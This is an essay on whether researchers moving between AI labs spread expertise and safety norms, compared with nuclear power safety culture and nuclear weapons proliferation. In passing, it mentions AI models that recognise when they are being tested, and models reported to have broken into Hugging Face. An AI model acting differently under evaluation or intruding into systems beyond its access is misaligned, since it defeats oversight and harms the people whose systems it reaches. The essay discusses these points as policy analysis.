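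Nuclear power shows that workers can bring a strict safety culture to a new employer, though the transfer can go wrong. American nuclear plants got many of their operators from the Navy, where Admiral Hyman Rickover had built the reactor programme around long training, written procedures and personal responsibility. Utilities were glad to hire people with those habits. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

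The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 were Navy veterans. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor, but a misleading gauge led them to think there was too much water. Both the Navy and the plant had trained them never to let the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill up completely. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The men had kept to their training, but a rule that usually made sense was dangerous in this situation. An AI researcher who changes labs could make a similar mistake by trusting a test that worked on the old lab's models when the new lab's models are better at recognising tests.

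After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and it recruited many other Navy veterans. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), inspectors compared every plant with the industry's best practice, and the institute's leaders presented the results to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, although the government had also tightened its rules.

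The Navy veterans had worked in the plants before 1979, but afterwards some of them had an organisation behind them, access to every plant and the attention of the people in charge. Utilities also had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and they were not competing to build the first reactor of a new kind. AI labs have the same reason to cooperate, but they have much more to gain by getting ahead than utilities did.

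AI's closest equivalent to the nuclear inspectors is still small. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Assessors who visit several labs could carry skills between them without making a rival's models stronger, provided they keep technical secrets. To carry norms as well, they would need a way to ensure that a chief executive who ignores a bad report faces consequences, as the nuclear inspectors had.

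## Does the freedom to leave give researchers power over labs?

A chief executive can ignore a worrying safety report with few consequences unless the people who wrote it might leave for a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). The threat of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more carefully to people they could lose. Loyalty delays exit, which leaves more time for voice.

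But when people can leave, there may be less pressure for change from within, which Hirschman called "voice". His example was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered its losses. A rich lab whose most worried researchers leave could end up in the same position.

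Managers who care only about money should agree to a demand from staff when refusing would cost the lab more on average than agreeing. If staff would leave with probability *p* after a refusal, losing them would cost *L*, and agreeing would cost *C*, then managers should agree when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, if losing a team would cost $1 billion and there is a 30% chance that it will leave if refused, the lab should pay up to $300 million to keep it. The calculation is the same whether the team wants a risky model delayed or higher pay.

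For a few people, *L* is very large. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars have given top researchers enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

### The letter that brought Altman back

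OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman was back as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

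The link between staff pressure and Altman's return is well documented. Employees put their demand and their threat to leave in writing, and the board gave way almost at once. Zafar's *OpenAI's Employees Saved Sam Altman & Secured His Return Says Report* relays a New York Times account that also credits the staff. But investors mobilised alongside the employees, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose recollections appear in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

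The letter called the board incompetent and complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. It didn't ask for more caution. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and Brockman remembers them cancelling their Thanksgiving plans to gather in people's gardens and decide what to do. They also had money at stake. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, notes that OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, and that nearly 800 employees stood to profit. Some people may have signed because almost everyone around them had. We can't tell from the signatures alone which of these motives led people to sign.

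How the revolt affected safety depends partly on why the board acted. According to TBPN Digest, directors had found that Altman misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the firing. Even if WilmerHale is right, the staff defeated the one body with the formal power to restrain the company, and later directors know that staff could do the same to them.

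### The price of speaking after leaving

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many of them these shares were worth far more than their salary, so keeping the freedom to say why they had left could cost them a lot of money.

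Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, refused to sign the agreement. Altman apologised after the Vox report and said he had not known about the terms. Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese essay based on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left leading labs.

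Former staff clearly contributed to this change, since they gave reporters the story and some of the documents. There is much less evidence that current researchers forced it by threatening to quit. Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger had just resigned, so OpenAI's managers had reason to avoid upsetting anyone else. But the bad publicity alone might have been enough to cause the change.

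Kokotajlo raised his concerns inside OpenAI before he left. In the interview he said that its leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. Hirschman saw something similar among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. The government gave them a recognised role as dissenters, which eased their consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A lab with lively internal debate may therefore be no easier for researchers to influence than one where nobody speaks up.

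### The 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. They said every company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later 1,171.

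OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the petition, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). This was easy to do because the petition was addressed to the government rather than to employers and did not yet call for anyone to slow down. The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies announced plans for pacing that autumn, but because their own leaders had signed, nobody can tell whether pressure from staff led to those plans.

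The petition may still have made it easier for researchers to pressure labs later. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A researcher who would object only if others did can now look up more than a thousand people, many at competing labs, who share at least part of the worry.

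### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on making models more capable. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

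According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. At least one other current employee also publicly agreed with Coxon.

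Amodei called for pacing the frontier that same month, and in November Anthropic delayed its next big training run. The timing suggests a link to Coxon's resignation, but Amodei had signed the July petition before Coxon resigned, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. The public evidence shows that the resignation changed what people outside Anthropic knew about its researchers' fears, but not whether it changed the company's plans.

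Coxon's case also shows why moving between labs may do little for someone who wants caution. He told New York Magazine that people at Anthropic argued about the risks constantly and politely, and that he decided to leave after hearing the company's research plans for the coming year. Jeff Wu, who had also worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in the same interviews that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because the benefits were so large, while Anthropic stressed the risks and relied on a story in which its competitors were evil. Each argument led its lab to build stronger models. Coxon's departure helped no competitor because he left the industry altogether, but it also meant that labs no longer had to bargain with him.

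### Did staff change OpenAI's lobbying?

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits of AI developers. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the audit rules have since become law.

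This is the staff's claim, and OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions. The order of events fits OpenAI's account at least as well as the staff's. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). People close to the labs also told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure may still have determined how quickly OpenAI moved, or which bills it chose.

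The evidence is better for Brockman's political donations. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the fund. At the end of September the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the rest of the money. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, links his decision to an intense backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages and credits the employees with the decision.

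Messages from the time are stronger evidence than employees' later recollections, although critics outside OpenAI were also attacking the donations. The victory was also partial, because the couple had already given $25 million, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, which cites Reuters. The fund was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the gift was personal.

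Researchers' influence over their lab's lobbying could matter more for catastrophic risk than their influence over a single release. If researchers at OpenAI persuade it to stop fighting an audit law and the law passes, it also binds xAI, whose own staff may not want audits or may lack the power to demand them. But sought-after researchers could also use their bargaining power to push their employer to oppose regulation.

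### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about AI risk. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

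OpenAI said the three fired safety team members had mishandled sensitive information, and later that they had committed a serious breach of trust. It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter, and each gave a separate account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group auditing the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked for that access to be removed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed specific reasons, though it told her it had found a pattern of violations.

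Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right, and most employees probably can't either. An employee who thinks there is even a 20% chance that OpenAI fired Korbak for being too open with an auditor has a good reason to tell the next auditor less. The letter warned of this effect. It also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR, but in November the company let METR examine its models from inside the company, so that fear has mostly not come true so far.

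The law gives such employees limited help. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protections mainly cover reports to the authorities or inside the company, so they might not cover a frank conversation with an outside auditor.

### Who can afford to object?

Researchers who own shares in their lab have a personal reason to prefer growth. Someone who holds $20 million of stock loses $400,000 if a delay lowers the company's value by 2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and a scandal is more costly just before such a sale. Wealth can have the opposite effect once people have sold their shares, because they can afford to resign or be fired. A lab's staff might therefore become bolder after it goes public.

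Resignations also change the balance of opinion among those who remain. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would support delaying a model, and half of them resign in protest. That leaves 15 supporters among 85 researchers, so the share falls from 30% to 18%. If the lab replaces those who left with people who are happy with its plans, the share falls to 15%. The people who left may have more influence outside, as Kokotajlo did over the exit agreements, but they can no longer object in a release meeting.

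Labs can replace some dissenters more easily than others. Losing the designer of its next training run costs a lab more money than losing someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, so the people with the most bargaining power are often not the ones who know most about the risks. Safety specialists have more power if capability researchers would leave with them, in the kind of mass departure that nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

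AI may reduce every researcher's bargaining power. Axios reports that some researchers fear this will happen as models take over more of the work. If it does, staff will have the least influence over their employers when AI automates AI research, the stage that most worried the petition's signers.

### Do more employers give researchers more power?

More employers make it easier to leave, which raises *p* in the calculation above. They may also make replacements easier to find, which lowers *L*. Suppose that with one competitor, a team has a 10% chance of leaving and losing it would cost the lab $1 billion. The lab should pay up to $100 million to prevent this. With five competitors, the chance might rise to 40%. If the loss falls to $400 million, the lab should pay up to $160 million to meet the team's demands, so the team has gained power. If the loss falls to $150 million, the lab should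 pay at most $60 million, so the team has lost power.

For the most sought-after scientists, *L* probably falls very little. Every lab wants the same few people, so a lab that loses one has to outbid a competitor for a replacement, and the person who left may be helping a competitor catch up. These researchers gain from having more employers to choose from. A safety specialist with a more common skill may gain much less.

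Having more employers to choose from also helps researchers win some demands more than others. A researcher who wants higher pay can use an offer from any lab, but one who wants longer testing needs an offer from a lab that tests for longer. If every lab is racing, threatening to join another one does little to stop the race. Hirschman noticed that companies with equally bad products can keep swapping dissatisfied customers, and none needs to improve because each gains about as many as it loses. Labs could swap dissenters in the same way, but so far the movement has been uneven. SignalFire found that engineers were much more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. That gives OpenAI a reason to look more careful, if engineers are leaving because Anthropic seems more careful and not because they want its shares.

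The 2023 revolt succeeded with only one alternative employer, Microsoft, which could take the whole staff at once and had enough chips for them to continue their work. The same threat would have been much less believable if the alternative had been ten small labs that could each hire a few dozen people. A united staff therefore has the most power when a large competitor could hire them all. But that power is hard to use to make AI development more cautious, because carrying out the threat would give the competitor everything the staff know about building models.

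Researchers at several labs could avoid this problem by making the same demand of all their employers at once. No lab could then replace its dissenters by hiring from the others, and a lab that agreed to the demand would not fall behind the others. People who have worked at several labs are well placed to organise this because they know whom to ask. The petition brought many of the right people together, but its signatories asked Washington for help and did not threaten to stop work.

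## How did expertise spread between nuclear weapons programmes?

Governments have tried much harder to stop nuclear weapons scientists from helping rivals than any AI lab has tried to keep its researchers. They used security clearances, travel bans and prison sentences, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Historians know a fair amount about which programmes had stolen documents, which had experienced staff and how long each took to build a bomb. This allows a rough comparison of how much a programme can learn from documents and from people.

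### Why a design is not a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb-making depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it. If every designer retired without training a successor, a later government would have to repeat something like the original invention, even if it had the old documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

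MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws some of its evidence for this argument from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs as part of the wartime Manhattan Project. Physicists badly underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the only hard part would be producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought in 1942 that about three experienced theorists and three younger ones could handle the theory. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The basic physics was largely settled by early 1943, and most of the unexpected work was engineering.

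MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers in the late 1980s. The designers said that even their best computer models left out important physics, so they used their judgement to decide when to trust the results. A new recruit with a relevant physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the country had only about fifty good designers. One had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

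The designers had a reason to stress tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that experts lose their skills without practice is a good argument against a ban. But the few who favoured a ban didn't deny the importance of tacit knowledge either. A bigger weakness in their account is that nearly all of them had worked on advanced weapons, which leave much less room for error than crude ones. The history of how the bomb spread is better evidence about crude weapons.

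### What moved, and how long each programme took

The dates below come from the same book. They run from the start of serious development to the first successful test.

| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed stolen description, but no staff | 1945–1949 | 4 |
| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 | 5 |
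| Livermore (US) | Los Alamos's documents, a few of its people, and fissile material | 1952–1955 | 2.5 |
| France | Scientists who had worked on materials, not on weapon design | 1955–1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, with little on weapon design | about 1955–1964 | 9 |

The Soviet bomb programme is the clearest case of codified knowledge spreading without the people who produced it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet designers already had an idea of their own but decided that a copy was safer. Nobody on their team had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the copy took them four years, although Stalin gave it the highest priority. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that they had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Officials questioned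 why he needed as many as the seventy people he requested, but he eventually needed several times that number.

Khariton had some reason to play down what spies had contributed. The documents saved effort because they gave his team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The Soviet Union also spent much of the four years building a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, so that period doesn't show how long it takes to understand a stolen design.

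Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, who remembered the work very well because he had been reporting it to Moscow. After a 1946 American law ended the collaboration, the returning scientists wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain from repeating the laborious work of Los Alamos. It mostly did not, because they had not worked on every part of the project and could describe the finished components much better than they could make them. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons, and the bomb Britain tested that year differed noticeably from the one the scientists had set out to copy.

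Britain had far more first-hand experience than the Soviet Union, but its programme took a year longer. This is evidence against the view that experienced people matter most. The most likely explanation is that Stalin's scientists got whatever they asked for, while British departments with other priorities resisted releasing skilled staff and the country had less to spend on fissile material. Britain's twenty experienced people did not make up for these disadvantages. Similarly, xAI, which had many chips, caught up faster than Anthropic, whose founders had helped build GPT-3.

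### Livermore as a spin-off laboratory

Livermore, which the US government set up in California in 1952, comes closest to an AI spin-off lab. Its founder, Teller, had fallen out with Los Alamos. Staff with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's secret documents, and the lab didn't have to produce its own fissile material. But only a small minority of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon before, and a core group of about forty from Berkeley included about twenty physicists just out of their PhDs. The quarrel also made it harder to work with the people at Los Alamos who knew more.

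Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A larger test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955.

Dennis takes this as an excellent example of how little documents can do without experience. The example is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying new designs and materials. An experienced team might have failed with them too. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, at least up to the mid-1990s, when MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their view. A cautious newcomer could apparently succeed first time if it was willing to spend years preparing. Livermore may have lacked the judgement to know which new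 ideas were too ambitious for beginners, which is a kind of research taste.

### Khan, Qian and the scientists who went home

The Soviet Union gave China's programme a great deal of help, but hardly any of it concerned the weapon itself. Moscow trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but it never delivered the prototype bomb it had promised in 1957. The Soviet experts in China included two weapons designers, whom their hosts remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, the designers left behind some shredded papers that were still legible, and the Chinese used them.

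Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile programme, had earlier helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government accused him of Communist sympathies and took away his clearance. It then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China. China fired a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

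China's missile programme also had Soviet missiles to copy and other Chinese scientists who had trained abroad, so Qian does not deserve all the credit. His deportation came after a five-year delay, and any American secrets he remembered were old by 1955. He was still valuable to China because he could teach and could decide what a poor country should attempt first, and that sort of knowledge goes out of date slowly.

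In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges and the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan lacked enriched uranium most of all, and it built its enrichment programme on this knowledge.

China reportedly then gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. According to Dennis, who relies on press reports, this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani bomb. American officials likewise told reporters that Pakistan needed several years to master the design, which China had already tested. One said that a cookbook doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Of the two transfers, the one that came with a person helped more, which suggests that the person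 made a difference. But enriching uranium and designing a weapon are different tasks, and all of this evidence rests on what officials chose to tell journalists about a secret programme.

Khan later offered Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Iraq is a better-documented failure, because international inspectors dismantled its programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought advanced equipment from half a dozen Western countries, but after some fifteen years it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid had destroyed a reactor in 1981, but assessments also blamed a shortage of skilled people, whom money and documents could not replace, at least not in that time.

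Very few of the people in these stories were foreigners lured from a rival programme. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that countries that succeeded almost never recruited weapons scientists from abroad. They sent their own people abroad to train, often under the cover of a civilian energy programme, and brought them back. South Africa posted scientists to American and German nuclear laboratories in the 1960s, and five of its laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, near Chicago. Khan and Qian also learned at leading institutions abroad and then helped build weapons programmes at home, though neither had gone abroad on a government's orders to learn bomb-making. This is more like a researcher leaving OpenAI to found a lab than one leaving to join Google.

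Programmes still had gaps in expertise after their trainees returned. Carrigan describes how Iran's engineers had full instructions for building centrifuges but kept losing machines because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts. The engineers eventually found the cause themselves, though a visiting expert might have spotted it in a day.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore tested the opposite view, that public science was already enough to design a bomb. It asked recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design one from unclassified sources. National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records of this "Nth Country Experiment", named after the unknown next country to go nuclear. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden joined in 1965 and took over when Pipkorn left. They could use the laboratory's computers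 but no secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

The two remaining physicists finished a design in the winter of 1966 after about three person-years of work. Experts at Livermore judged that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The physicists thought they could have finished a simpler design much sooner, but they had chosen a harder one partly because it was more interesting. Reviewers commented that a real government might care more about quick results.

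The result is strong evidence against the idea that nobody can design a bomb without learning from someone who has done it. It is weaker evidence about whether the three physicists could have made one. The plan assumed that their imaginary country would supply explosives plants, workshops and a plutonium industry costing about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The work involved in that part had surprised Los Alamos, Khariton and the British, and the three physicists never had to do it. It also helped that they knew a bomb was possible, had twenty years of published physics to read, and were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When an official asked if any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who supervised the experiment, suggested that they could not.

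Another objection to the tacit-knowledge thesis is that whether knowledge is tacit may depend on who is trying to pass it to whom. Drawings that are useless to a student may be enough for an engineer who has worked with similar materials for twenty years. If the objection is right, there is no fixed stock of unwritten knowledge that disappears when the last designer dies.

MacKenzie and Spinardi grant much of this. They wrote that people from a similar technical background can fill the gaps in written instructions, and that work in nuclear power and conventional explosives teaches relevant skills. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. This leaves a more modest thesis, that a programme without experienced people takes longer, costs more and makes more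 mistakes. When AI researchers change labs, how much they pass on depends heavily on what their new colleagues already know. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Google could pass on more in a short conversation than in a month of talking at a company that had never trained a large model, because people at Google already understand nearly all of the work.

### The brain drain that mostly didn't happen

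When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, tens of thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons suddenly had almost no income. Western governments expected Iran, North Korea or Iraq to hire some of them. If experienced people are the quickest way to spread a dangerous technology, there should be evidence of this from the following decade.

The expected mass departure of Russian scientists to countries such as Libya, North Korea and Pakistan never happened. Carrigan notes that many scientists emigrated, but to the West, even though all three countries had weapons programmes at the time that could presumably have used them. Most of the scientists Russia lost moved to other occupations. According to *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025), roughly half of Russia's researchers left science during the 1990s and 2000s for business, teaching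 or technical jobs.

There were exceptions. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers a specialised skill, although the man said he was not a nuclear physicist. Knowledge also left through foreign students who came to learn from the experts, a route that few had been watching and that Parrish and Robinson (2000) called "brain drain through training". In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while Western programmes concentrated on checking which experts were leaving.

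Those programmes, five of them created by the United States, paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research and tried to find them permanent civilian jobs. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner found that they claimed to have "engaged" tens of thousands of experts but never created more than a few thousand jobs. People on short research contracts counted as engaged, and giving out those contracts was easier than turning weapons designers into businessmen. The programmes also shifted towards younger scientists who expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex, and away from the older ones with few other prospects, who had been the original concern.

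Even by official counts, American-funded projects reached only a minority of senior weapons scientists. In 2000, GAO, the US government's auditor, put the number at about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000, or between 9% and 22%. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that one of the American programmes had paid many people who claimed no weapons experience. According to the environmental group Bellona, they made up more than half of the 6,450 scientists in GAO's sample and received about 40% of the money the projects paid to staff. Officials at some institutes said the money had also helped them recruit young scientists.

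Survey evidence suggests that the payments may have helped. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, by Ball and Gerber, reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. The conference version, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that about 20% would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no difference. However, scientists who apply for Western grants may already have preferred the West. Few scientists actually went, which shows that being willing to consider such work is far from doing it.

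The best causal evidence comes from a private charity's grants to ordinary scientists. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any Soviet basic scientist who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. More than 26,000 people received it. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists just above the three-paper line with otherwise similar scientists just below it. The grant more than doubled recipients' publications and kept people in science, but it reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant, for the research teams of the most cited scientists, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept recipients productive enough to interest foreign employers.

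So modest payments can keep experts at work, but their effect on where experts go is less certain. The payments probably don't explain why so few weapons scientists went to Iran or North Korea, since the US government was not paying most senior ones at any given time. Language, family, loyalty, the Russian security services and better offers from the West are all plausible reasons, and nobody has separated their effects. AI researchers face almost none of these obstacles when they move to a competing lab in San Francisco.

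### Where the comparison with AI holds

Fissile material and computing power are both expensive, physical and hard to hide, and expertise achieves little without them. Building the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, took 45,000 workers at the peak. Universities with good AI researchers but no chips are stuck in much the same way as bomb designers without fissile material. But a company can rent computing power openly and reuse the same chips after a failed experiment, so it can learn by trial and error much faster than a bomb programme could, and make up for some missing know-how by spending more. The frontier labs also all have plenty of chips, so the value of know-how is easier to see among them than among programmes short of material. Livermore is the nuclear case that most resembles them in this respect, and the one where inexperience showed most plainly.

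**States and firms.** States could use passports, oaths and prison to keep their scientists. Moves like Khan's were rare, and the scientists usually did not return. AI researchers move legally, in groups, and sometimes back again within a year. A rival lab that discovers a gap in its expertise can hire the missing specialist, which the British could not do after 1946. Judging by the nuclear record therefore probably underestimates what hiring can do. Delay may also matter more in AI. A government that got the bomb a year late still had the bomb, but a year is several times the gap between the leading AI labs, so a delay that long may be enough to decide who leads.

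**Secret designs and public science.** The Nth Country physicists succeeded with a library, and AI developers have a much better one, with published methods, working code and downloadable models. That makes a single researcher less necessary. The important difference, though, is that someone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them perfectly and run them on ordinary rented chips, whereas Pakistan received a complete weapon design and still had to learn to manufacture it. The need for tacit knowledge is a barrier only to building the next model. The reassuring lesson from nuclear programmes, that documents alone get a thief surprisingly little, therefore applies to training methods but not to trained models.

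The know-how a recruit brings goes out of date sooner in AI than it did in nuclear weapons programmes. The Soviet Union's 1949 copy of the American bomb changed world politics despite being four years behind, whereas an AI model four years behind the frontier is worth almost nothing to a company. Once a bomb programme had built a working atomic bomb, it could learn the rest through its own work. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than the Americans had. An AI lab has to keep making new advances, so it needs a steady supply of new know-how.

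This last difference matters a lot in a race between labs but much less for misuse. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because better models exist. That kind of danger has a fixed threshold, as the bomb did, and each developer that crosses it is one more that has to keep its model from being stolen or misused.

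## Did nuclear safety methods spread as well?

Every country that built nuclear weapons had to prevent accidental explosions and unauthorised use. A failure abroad could be nearly as dangerous as one at home, because a single unauthorised launch might start a war, so the United States had a reason to make even its enemies' weapons safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to study four occasions when the United States could have done so.

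Ding argues that whether a nuclear safety technology spread depended on how complex it was. One government can share a simple device with another by describing the idea. For a complex device, engineers from both countries have to meet repeatedly and trust each other, because much of the knowledge is tacit. If the same is true of AI, simple safety methods will reach every lab without anyone changing jobs, but complex ones will need people to bring them.

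### From a combination lock to a whole warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Allied forces had partial control of the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, and Congress worried about who could set them off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all of these weapons. The earliest versions were little more than combination locks with a three- or four-digit code. Some blocked an electrical circuit, and others blocked the opening through which the nuclear material had to pass. These locks were simple enough that an engineer in Moscow who heard they existed could design one without seeing it.

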